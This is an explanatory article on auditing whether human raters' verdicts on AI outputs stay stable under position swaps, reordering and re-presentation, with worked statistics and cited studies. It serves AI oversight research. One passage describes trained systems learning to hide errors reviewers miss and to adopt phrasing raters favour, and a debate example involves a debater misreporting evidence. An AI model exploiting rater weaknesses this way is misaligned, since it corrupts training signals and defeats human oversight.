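# Designing invariance audits of human rater verdicts: paraphrase, reordering and re-presentation

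## What an invariance audit of raters is

An invariance audit is a planned test of whether people's judgments of AI outputs stay the same when something changes that should not affect them. These people, called raters, are annotators, experts or staff whom AI developers ask to score outputs or choose between them. An item is what a rater sees before giving one judgment (a response, a pair of responses, or an argument). A verdict is the score or choice the rater records. In a typical audit, a rater compares two responses on Monday and sees the same two on Thursday with left and right swapped. If the rater now prefers the other response, their verdict has changed even though the responses are the same.

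Survey researchers ran tests like this long before chatbots. In Converse's 1964 study, people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their answers barely correlated. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes that finding and raises the same doubt about the data that AI developers train on.

### Where the verdicts go

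Most large language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict from those verdicts which responses people prefer. Developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well with the reward model. The procedure assumes, as Ghafouri and colleagues spell out, that each rater has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures that preference, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. The reward model learns only from the verdicts, so if the side of the screen on which a response appeared influenced some of them, that influence enters the training data.

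Human verdicts also matter outside training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage of alignment work, from curating data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use. One proposal for overseeing very capable systems is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, often a person, picks the winner, so the item being judged is a whole transcript.

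Some verdicts are easy to check, for example by running code against its tests or a proof through a proof checker, but many are not. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where success is hard to specify and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say how. Problems arise on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far an experiment on one model bears on the safety of the next. An answer key for such a task would have to come from the same kind of people whose judgment is in doubt.

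### The case for auditing without an answer key

If one response in a pair is better, a rater who picks response A on one showing and response B on another has been wrong once. An auditor can count these reversals without knowing which response is better. If 100 raters each judge the pair twice and 30 reverse themselves, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 15%. The true rate may be far higher. If the choice is a matter of taste and neither response is better, a reversal means only that the rater had no settled preference, but the reward model will still learn from the verdict as if the rater had one.

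A rater is consistent if their verdicts on the same item agree with each other, and accurate if those verdicts match the truth. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, can be perfectly consistent while judging the wrong thing, and no invariance audit will detect that kind of error.

Weaknesses in raters matter more when their verdicts are used to train a system, because the system's mistakes are then not random. Training discourages errors that raters spot and mark down, but it rewards outputs whose errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left in AI-generated research will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that more training could make them even harder to see. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but it needs few assumptions. It also implies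 that some rater weaknesses matter more than others. A preference for the response on the left of the screen mostly adds error to the data, because the system doesn't control where its responses appear. It does control their wording, so if raters respond to phrasing over substance, the system will learn to produce the phrasing they prefer.

Designers of debate protocols also want stable judges, because their protocols break a large claim into smaller ones until a person can judge a piece directly, and the breakdown has to tolerate a few mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that holds if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose a debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one "supporting" paper at random has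 at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported one. If she had instead said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn the result, and the opponent would need to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's protocol, a debater loses if so small an error would overturn her argument.

Their guarantee concerns the structure of the argument, though. It models the human judge as a function that returns one fixed answer to each question, and whether real judges behave like that is an empirical matter. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a looser model in which a person's answer is drawn from a probability distribution. Noise in the answers is then tolerable if the protocol samples enough of them, but more samples don't correct systematic error, because they come from the same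 skewed distribution.

*Cognitive Science*, a 2025 research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs. Because proving stability may be impossible, the agenda calls for experiments with human subjects on the effects of small perturbations, and lists this among questions on which AISI staff are "not aware of prior work".

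The work that has appeared since is not quite what AISI described. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) comes closest. In its preregistered design, people judge AI debates in which one side benefits from a known bias, such as anchoring, a weakness for jargon or a preference for length. The design compares these with baseline debates. It planned for 400 participants, with 5 judging each manipulated debate and 20 judging each baseline debate. Because each participant judges only one debate, the design can detect whether judges as a group lean towards the favoured side, but not whether an individual judge would reverse a verdict. A related project, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, comes close to a pure invariance question: whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side of a debate to the other.

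Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human decisions and found that reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. They could measure accuracy because they had written a true and a false statement for every question. They also prepared each debate in both argument orders. This is counterbalancing, which means assigning orders or versions so that each appears equally often in each position. It keeps a bias towards one position from skewing the average, but the bias remains in the individual verdicts. Only an audit would show how large it is.

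### Five changes that should not matter

An auditor can change an item's position, its place in a sequence, the time of judging, the state of the rater, or the wording.

A position swap exchanges the places of two responses, such as left and right on the screen or first and second on the page, without changing their texts. Which response is better depends on the texts, so a rater should still prefer the same one after the swap. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, states the exact rule for AI judges: after the swap, every A should become a B, every B should become an A, and every tie should stay a tie.

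Sequence covers the order in which a rater sees items during a session and the order of arguments within an item. A mediocre answer may look good after three bad ones, even though the answer hasn't changed. Order within a debate is harder to isolate. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can lean towards the second speaker when that speaker has read the first one's argument. Such a speaker can also reply to that argument, which is a substantive advantage, so an audit of sequence has to reorder finished texts.

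Re-presentation tests the effect of time by showing a rater an item they have already judged. The gap between the two showings, called the washout interval, has to be long enough that the rater does not answer from memory. A response does not get better or worse over a week, so the verdict should stay the same unless the rater has learned something relevant in between. Yet in one existing dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They were looking for large discrepancies, so the case does not show how often this happens.

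Rater state is everything about the person that can vary while the item stays the same, such as fatigue, hurry, mood and what they were doing an hour ago. Advice on a drug dose is as safe at the end of a shift as at the start, so a rater's verdict on it shouldn't change. But there is good theoretical reason to expect that it will sometimes change. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Zaller's account, in which people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from whichever are salient. A tired rater may well call up different ones. AISI raises a related worry that people who monitor AI activity for rare misbehaviour find it hard to sustain attention because nearly everything they see is fine.

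An audit can reword the item or the instructions. If two phrasings make the same claim on the same evidence, a verdict on the claim should be the same for both. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varied the instructions. It gave ten annotators paraphrased versions of one rating task and made sure that nobody rated the same example under two versions back to back.

Of the five changes, wording is the hardest to defend as one that should not matter, because a paraphrase can unintentionally alter the meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently phrased one. They treat the two requests as equivalent. However, one describes rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other describes maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A lay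 reader could honestly find the first more alarming, which might justify a gap of 15 points but would be hard to accept as a reason for a gap of 100.

### Flips, baselines and net shifts

A flip is a change of verdict by the same rater between two versions, or two showings, of an item. Raters flip even on unchanged items because they waver over close calls, skim a paragraph they read properly the last time, or click the wrong button. The baseline flip rate is the share of verdicts that flip when an auditor shows an item again unchanged, and it can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who returned after three days preferred the same response in only 68% of comparisons.

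A rater pool is the group of people who supply the verdicts, described by its average behaviour and its spread. Suppose 100 raters from one pool judge a pair of responses twice, a week apart, with left and right swapped the second time, and 30 reverse their verdicts. Another 100 raters from the same pool judge the same pair twice, also a week apart, with nothing changed, and 24 reverse theirs. This baseline of 24 shows that most of the 30 reversals would have happened anyway, and that the swap accounts for an excess of about 6. If the baseline were 4, the excess would be 26 and would point to a badly distorted task, while a baseline of 30 would leave no evidence of a position effect.

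The effect of the swap has to be judged from the gap between 30 and 24, because neither figure alone measures the effect of position. The 24 measures how unsteady the raters are on this pair, and it would be the same whichever side they favoured. With groups of 100, a gap of 6 could be due to chance.

Researchers who test AI judges take the same precaution. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a model judge an identical input ten times in some runs, and treats the instability under changes that carry no information as a floor for its other tests. Human studies often save effort by combining the repeat with the changed presentation. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two responses were saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. This is a fair check on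 general consistency, but it can't show whether the delay or the reversal caused the eight changed ratings.

Flips also have a direction, which the net shift measures as the change in the share of raters choosing an option when the version changes. Suppose 60 of the 100 raters in the swap group chose response A when it was on the left. After the swap, 20 of them switch to B, and 10 others switch from B to A. Thirty raters have flipped, and A's share has fallen from 60% to 50%, a net shift of 10 points. If 15 had switched each way, there would still have been 30 flips but no net shift. Flips that cancel out reduce precision, which the developer can restore by adding raters. A net shift stays in the data however many raters there are, unless the developer counterbalances.

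Inconsistent raters can score systematically higher or lower than consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than more consistent raters did, and that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

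Which of these quantities an auditor can observe depends on whether the same people judge both versions. In a within-rater design they do, so the auditor sees every flip and its direction, but needs a washout interval and a separate baseline group or condition. In a between-rater design each person judges only one version, once. Memory of the other version cannot interfere, and random assignment balances differences between people, up to chance. But the auditor can observe only the net shift, not individual flips. If 60% choose A in one group and 50% in the other, the auditor cannot tell whether 10% or 30% of people would have changed their minds. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person seldom rates the same output twice in the widely used RLHF datasets, so an auditor who wants to count flips will usually have to collect new verdicts.

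## Swapping the positions of two responses

A position swap is the easiest invariance audit to run because the auditor doesn't have to change any text. She can show each rater the two responses in one randomly chosen order or in both orders.

### One order per rater

For each rater who judges a pair of responses, X and Y, the software randomly places one on the left, with equal probability. The auditor records the side along with the verdict, then compares how often raters chose X when it was on the left and when it was on the right. If side makes no difference, the two shares should differ only by chance. Any gap beyond that is the net shift.

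*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two AI-written completions, one above the other. The extension randomised which completion appeared on top, logged the order and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Randomising protects the ranking of the models from position bias, but individual votes may still be affected, because users accept the top completion with tab but need shift and tab for the bottom one, and the median vote came only 7 seconds after the completions appeared.

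*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused these data but kept only the votes for the second completion, on the grounds that users may accept the first after barely looking at the second. This filter removes careless votes for the first completion, but the second wins every remaining vote, so the filtered data can't be used to estimate a position effect.

Shuffling the sides after raters have given their verdicts does not help either. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, pooled three existing sets of human preferences and randomly relabelled the responses in each pair as A and B. This is sensible preparation for testing AI judges, but people will appear to choose A about half the time in the relabelled data, no matter how strongly they favoured one side of the original screen.

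### A position term in the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which many developers use to train reward models, gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. An auditor can add a term for position:

logit P(first chosen) = s1 − s2 + d

P(first chosen) is the probability that a rater picks the response in the first position, such as the left or the top. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50% and positive above that. The scores of the responses in the first and second positions are s1 and s2. The advantage of being first is d. It is positive if raters lean towards the first position, negative if they lean towards the second, and zero if position has no effect. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting AI judges, traces order effects in this model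 to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

Suppose 100 raters judge a pair with X first and another 100 judge it with Y first, with these invented results:

| Order | Chose X | Chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 69 | 31 |
| Y first | 50 | 50 |

With X first, the log odds of choosing the first response are ln(69/31) = 0.80, so sX − sY + d = 0.80. With Y first, they are ln(50/50) = 0, so sY − sX + d = 0. Adding the two equations cancels the scores and leaves 2d = 0.80, so d = 0.40. Subtracting the second from the first gives sX − sY = 0.40. X's advantage over Y therefore equals the advantage of being first, so the two add up when X is first and cancel when Y is first.

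A d of 0.40 means that raters would pick the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.69, or from 53% to 67% ("Sample size and cost" covers how many verdicts an audit needs). X's average share over the two orders is 59.5%, close to the 59.9% the model estimates without any position effect. Randomising sides therefore removes nearly all of the position effect from the average, and the main reason to fit the extra term is to learn about the raters.

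If the auditor had shown everyone X first, she would have only the equation sX − sY + d = 0.80. X could be much better than Y with no position effect, or no better than Y with a large one. Extra raters would not help her tell which is true.

With many pairs, the auditor fits the same model as a logistic regression with one row per verdict, and d is the constant. This takes almost no extra work where the data already record sides. Chi and colleagues code the top model as +1, the bottom model as −1 and the outcome as whether the top one won, so adding a constant to their model would estimate d. In *RSI Arena*, visitors compared anonymous chatbot answers side by side, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted terms for answer length, headers, lists and bold text but none for side. Omitting that term does little harm to the ranking as long as sides are random, but it leaves any preference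 voters have for one side unmeasured.

The model also assumes that position adds the same amount to the log odds of every pair. On an even pair, a d of 0.40 raises the first response's share of verdicts from 50% to 60%. If 95% of raters would prefer the first response without any position effect, the same d raises its share only to 96.6%. The model therefore implies that position matters mostly on close calls. This is plausible, but an auditor should check it by fitting d separately to close and lopsided pairs.

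A simpler summary, which needs no logarithms, is the mean across the two orders and the difference between them. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports both in an audit of AI decision models. In the invented example, the mean is 59.5% and the difference is 19 points. The difference is easier to explain to a manager than d, but it depends on how close the pair was. A d of 0.40 produces a difference of 20 points on an even pair and about 4 on a pair that would otherwise split 95 to 5, so d is better for comparing tasks or rater pools.

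### Both orders for the same rater

In the within-rater version, 100 raters each judge the pair twice, once in each order. Half of them see X first on the first occasion and half see Y first, so that a drift in opinion between the occasions does not pass for a position effect. The auditor records which response each rater chose:

| | Chose X when Y was first | Chose Y when Y was first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
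| Chose X when X was first | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Chose Y when X was first | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The totals match those in the earlier table, and an auditor who showed each rater only one order would see only these totals. The inner cells show that 63 raters kept their verdict and 37 changed it. Among the 37 who changed, 28 picked whichever response came first both times, and 9 picked whichever came second both times.

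Some of the 37 flips come from wavering rather than position. A rater with no side preference may still waver, choosing X with probability p on each occasion. He then picks the first position twice with probability p(1 − p), and the second position twice with the same probability. Wavering alone should therefore produce about equal numbers of the two kinds of flip, so the surplus of 19 is evidence of a lean towards the first position. The auditor can see this surplus without a separate baseline group.

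She can also get d from the flips alone. Multiplying the odds of choosing the first response in the two orders cancels the scores and leaves e^(2d), which is also the expected ratio between the two kinds of flip, so here d = ½ ln(28/9) = 0.57. This is larger than the 0.40 from the totals because raters differ in taste, and those with firm preferences hardly respond to position, which dilutes the effect in the pooled shares.

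A baseline is still needed when raters lean in opposite directions. If half the pool favours the left and half the right, the two kinds of flip balance and d stays near zero, even though position is distorting many verdicts. The flip rate would still exceed the baseline. Giving each rater several pairs helps because a single flip is weak evidence of a rater's bias, while a rater who picks the left response both times on eight pairs out of ten has a habit of favouring that side.

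Ghafouri and colleagues define a rater's order consistency as the share of swapped pairs on which the rater gives the same verdict in both orders. They read a low value as a sign of satisficing (settling for the first acceptable option), anchoring, or failure to carry out the task. That reading needs a baseline for how consistently raters judge unchanged pairs. When raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* re-judged unchanged pairs, their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Raters like these would score badly on order consistency over close pairs even if they had no side preference.

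### Scoring ties

Many rating tasks let people answer "equal", which allows more outcomes after a swap than a flip or a match. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes into four types that work for human raters as well as AI judges. A consistent winner means the rater chose the same response in both orders. A strict reversal means the rater chose the same position in both orders, and so preferred a different response each time. A tie/preference disagreement means the rater answered "equal" in one order and chose a response in the other. A stable abstention means the rater answered "equal" in both orders.

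Suppose 100 raters judge a pair of responses in both orders. Fifty prefer the same response both times, 12 switch from one response to the other, 20 call a tie in only one order, and 18 call a tie in both. The strict reversal rate is 12%, counting only the raters who switched. Total order disagreement is 32%, because it also includes those who called a tie in only one order. Overall consistency is 68%, because raters who call a tie both times have given the same verdict twice.

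An auditor should report strict reversals and total disagreement side by side. Adding an "equal" button to a forced-choice task will nearly always lower the strict reversal rate, because some raters who would have chosen by position press the button instead. If they press it in only one order, their verdicts still depend on the order. But order dependence can also fall. When Zarei and colleagues gave AI judges an "equal" option and had them assess each criterion before deciding, total disagreement fell by 44% to 65% in all eight settings they tried.

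Ties also change what counts as a good score. *mimeo* (2026), a study that used AI judges, warns that agreement across a swap can't be compared with 50% once ties are allowed, because chance agreement depends on how often the judge uses each answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared responses on several criteria, and ties made up 13.8% of verdicts on overall quality but 94.6% of those on safety. A rater who answered at random at those rates, splitting the remaining answers evenly between the two positions, would agree with himself across a swap about 39% of the time on overall quality and about 90% of the time on safety. An auditor who saw only the 90% might wrongly conclude that the safety verdicts were stable.

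To fit the Bradley-Terry model, Huang and colleagues count each verdict of "tie" or "both are bad" as half a vote for each side. These verdicts made up 288 of their 1,291 accepted votes. Half votes are reasonable for ranking models, but they pull d towards zero. If 60 raters choose the first response and 40 the second, d for an even pair is 0.41. Adding 50 ties as half votes lowers it to 0.27, although the split among raters who made a choice is unchanged. It is safer to estimate d from the decided verdicts and report the share of ties next to it.

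### Pairs of identical responses

If both responses in a pair are the same text, s1 equals s2 and the model reduces to logit P(first chosen) = d. Each rater needs to see the pair only once, so memory of an earlier showing can't affect the verdict. If raters must choose and 60 of 100 choose the left copy, d is 0.41, which can't be explained by a difference in quality.

In a task that allows ties, the same item tests attention instead, because "equal" is the correct answer and any other answer suggests inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used identical pairs in this way, giving two to each of its eight annotators, who were rating similarity. They gave the maximum rating in 46 of 48 judgments and never went below 4 out of 5. This shows that the annotators were reading, but it can't reveal a preference for one side, because a similarity rating doesn't favor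 either response.

A rater who notices that the two responses in a pair are identical may decide that the software is broken and click whichever is closest. The result then measures what raters do when there is nothing to judge, and probably overestimates how much position matters on ordinary pairs. Auditors should use identical pairs rarely and also swap the positions of responses in real pairs.

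Some platforms rule out the check by design. When two models produce the same completion, Chi and colleagues show only one copy. This makes sense for a working programmer, but it prevents the tool from collecting its cleanest evidence about position. Huang and colleagues checked attention with battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round. Such battles catch raters who aren't reading, but they don't detect position bias, since even a rater who strongly favors the left-hand answer will reject one about the wrong subject.

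### Evidence from human raters

The best-known human result on position comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part. The psychologists found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments.

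The denials matter more for an audit than the size of the effect, because they suggest that asking raters whether position influenced them is a poor substitute for a swap. (Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.) More recently, in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choice. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials. Wu swapped the recorded choice, not the positions, so the study gives no estimate of d, but it does show that a rater's explanation is weak support for a verdict.

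The stocking study is a much weaker guide to the direction of a position effect. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reviews later work with mixed results. One replication found a right-side preference only when people were short of time, and a study of supermarket shelves in California found that shoppers favoured the middle row. The paper's own count at Japanese supermarkets found that, for products stocked in two rows, shoppers had taken 738 items from the right and 620 from the left. Because the items were identical, the position term can be calculated directly from these counts. With left as the first position, d = ln(620/738) = −0.17.

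Part of the shelf effect may come from which hand people use. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, people told to pick goods with their right hand took 62% from the right-most of four rows, and people told to use their left took 63% from the left-most. Raters at a screen don't reach for anything, but the interface can still make one choice slightly easier than the other, as the extra key in Copilot Arena does. Auditors should swap the texts without moving the buttons, then move the buttons in a separate test.

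*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is one of the larger human datasets on AI responses with a visible gap between the two positions. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, first scoring them separately and then choosing between them on a scale with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Most of the difference came from "slightly better" verdicts, at 18.5% against 14.8%, which fits the idea that position matters in close comparisons.

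A simpler explanation, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, in which case raters were just recognising better answers. The separate helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. These scores don't settle the matter, because annotators saw both responses while scoring, and a good impression of the later one could have raised its score too. The data can't separate s1 − s2 from d because each pair was shown in only one order. Showing a random subset of the pairs in reverse order to new annotators would have answered the question.

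Even if position caused the whole gap, the effect would be modest. Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, which corresponds to a d of about −0.13. A d of that size changes roughly 3 verdicts in 100 on an even pair and fewer on lopsided ones. For a rough comparison, Wu deliberately reversed preference labels before training reward models, and had to reverse 16% of them to halve the reward signal in a small model and 33% in a larger one. However, Wu also found that reversing labels on close pairs did far more harm than reversing the same number on clear ones, and a position effect would mainly change verdicts on close pairs.

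When training one type of reward model, Wang and colleagues also tried adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label adjusted to match. This stops the model from learning to favour one position. It can't correct a verdict that was wrong because of position, since the copy contains the same error with the sides reversed.

More recent human data have the same confound. Mikhailov and colleagues collected judgments on 2,205 pairs in seven languages from trained annotators, who spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and wrote out their reasons. Excluding ties, the annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. A position bias that large would be alarming in such careful raters, but A may have come from the better model more often. The paper tests for position bias by reversing the order, but only for AI judges.

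*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of visual quality, and individual annotators chose A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. This wide spread is a good reason to estimate d separately for each rater, but it is evidence of side preferences only if sides were assigned at random and the annotators judged comparable pairs.

The closest thing to a true swap in recent human data is in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, which showed eight annotators the same pairs of responses again in reversed order, at least 12 items after the originals. They repeated 18 of 24 ratings for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, slightly more than for overall similarity, and no rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. This is reassuring evidence that these annotators were consistent, but it is weak evidence about position effects, because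 the similarity of two responses doesn't depend on their order. In studies like this, the reversal mainly disguises the repeat, a use that belongs under "Showing the same item to the same rater again".

### Why swap rates for AI judges don't transfer

Swap data on AI judges are plentiful because calling a model a second time costs very little. The results vary widely. Under forced choice, the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs. Across the decision models in Mozo Quesada and colleagues, exchanging the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term for three AI judges on one set of summaries and got −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35, all towards the later response. Because AI judges differ this much from each other, they provide no typical figure to use for human raters.

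The direction of the position bias isn't stable either. Zarei and colleagues found that model judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the source article in the prompt. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them switched three of the four judges from preferring the first summary to preferring the second. Some models are also biased toward particular option letters. People may have their own habits, but there is no reason to expect those habits to depend on prompt layout in this way.

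The baselines differ too. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had an AI judge compare video edits made by people with edits made by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time in one position and 20.2% in the other. Repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent, so position must account for most of the change. For other models, position may account for very little. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts when given the same input again, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed two commercial models' answers about as often as repeating the question unchanged. People can also remember a pair they have already judged, whereas each call to a model starts afresh.

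## Changing the order of items and arguments

Raters usually work through a batch of items, often answer several questions about each one, and sometimes read a series of arguments before giving a verdict. An auditor can therefore vary the order of the items, the questions or the arguments.

If verdicts depend on the order of items, a response's score reflects which items happened to be near it in the queue as well as its quality. Some dependence is reasonable, though. A rater who has read twenty answers knows better what a good one looks like, and one answer may alert the rater to a mistake in the next.

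Answering one question can also change how a rater answers the next. If the two questions are about separate properties, such as whether a post is hateful and whether it is offensive, their order should not affect either answer. An overall score is different, because a rater who has just scored accuracy and clarity may give a more considered overall verdict than a rater who gives the overall score first.

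Arguments are the hardest to reorder fairly. A rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it rebuts, so an auditor should move only arguments that stand on their own. Even the order of those arguments can carry information. In a blog reply to critics of research on order effects, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2015) accepts Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood's example that a smile followed by a frown is different evidence from a frown followed by a smile.

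### Latin squares and Williams designs

Statisticians call an item's effect on later verdicts a carryover effect. Verdicts may also drift during a session regardless of the items, for example because raters grow stricter. An auditor has to show the items in several orders to separate these effects from the quality of the items.

Complete counterbalancing uses every possible order equally often. That takes 24 orders for four items, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are items, and puts each item in each position once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page of course notes, gives two Latin squares for four items:

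| Rater group | Plain square | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

Both squares stop drift from favouring any item. In the plain square, however, B comes straight after A in three groups and never straight after C or D. In the Williams square, each item comes straight after each other item exactly once. The design is named after Williams, whose *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949) showed how to build such squares. An even number of items needs as many orders as there are items, and an odd number needs twice as many, so five items and ten items both need ten orders.

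Suppose that four answers would score 80, 60, 50 and 30 out of 100 if raters saw each one alone. Suppose also that A makes the next answer look poor, so that raters take 10 points off whatever follows it. The Williams square would then produce these scores:

| Rater group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 80 | B: 50 | C: 50 | D: 30 |
| 2 | B: 60 | D: 30 | A: 80 | C: 40 |
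| 3 | C: 50 | A: 80 | D: 20 | B: 60 |
| 4 | D: 30 | C: 50 | B: 60 | A: 80 |

To estimate the carryover from A, the auditor compares each answer's score straight after A with its average score after the other two answers. B scored 50 after A and averaged 60 after C and D. C scored 40 after A and averaged 50 after B and D, while D scored 20 after A and averaged 30 after B and C. The average difference is −10 points, which is the effect built into the example.

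Quality cancels out because the auditor compares each answer with itself. Drift cancels out too, because the three scores after A come from the second, third and fourth positions, and the six comparison scores include two from each of those positions. The auditor leaves out the first column, where no answer came before. Real scores are noisy, so she needs several raters in each group, assigned at random. She would normally fit a regression with a term for each rater, item, position and preceding item, which makes the same comparison for all four answers at once.

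With the plain square, she would underestimate B. B would average 52.5 and C 50, although B is 10 points better, because B is the only answer that ever follows A and so the only one to lose points. In the Williams square, B, C and D each lose 2.5 points on average, so the gaps between them stay the same.

If every rater saw the order A B C D, B and C would both score 50. Nothing in the data would reveal the problem, and an auditor might mistake the raters' agreement for reliability.

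A Williams square balances carryover only from the immediately preceding item. Penn State's notes defend this because an item that doesn't affect the next verdict usually won't affect later ones. For batches of 50 or 100 items, it is simpler to give each rater a separate random order and record it.

### Sequence effects in crowd ratings

Many crowdsourcing projects randomise the order of items once, when they assemble a batch, and then show that order to everyone. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in existing data of this kind. They predicted each score from the same worker's previous score:

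score = b0 + b1 × previous score + b2 × expert score + noise

If workers respond only to the item in front of them, b1 is zero. A positive b1 means the previous score pulls the next one towards it, and a negative b1 means it pushes the next one away.

In one task, workers decided whether one text followed from another, and in a second, which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed reasonably well with experts, b1, the logistic regression coefficient for the previous answer, was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. A coefficient of −0.57 means that the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower after the same answer than after the other one. Workers may have been contrasting each item with the last. They may also have committed the gambler's fallacy by thinking that a "false" was due after a run of "true".

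When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect was in the opposite direction. Among reliable workers b1 was 0.03, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 3% of a standard deviation. Among workers whose ratings had failed quality checks, b1 was 0.19. For reliable workers the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they needed time to settle on how to use the scale. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations and instead used the crowd's average, which includes any sequence effect the workers shared.

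In their check on averages, when one worker scored each translation, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order.

Mathur and colleagues expected rankings of whole translation systems to remain valid despite order effects, because each system's output follows good and bad translations at random. Scores for individual translations remain biased, and they warned against training automatic metrics on those scores. Reward models also learn from verdicts on individual responses, so the warning applies to them.

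Giving each worker a separate order turns the shared bias into noise, which averages out but appears as disagreement between raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which randomised the order for each annotator, one annotator felt more alert to objectivity after a run of highly subjective texts and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. An annotator who had just read neutral reports might have scored the same texts higher, and a project manager could easily mistake the difference for carelessness. Spacing similar ratings apart may also help. Mathur and colleagues found no clear carryover for any single emotion when workers rated news headlines, possibly because six other ratings came between one rating of anger and the next.

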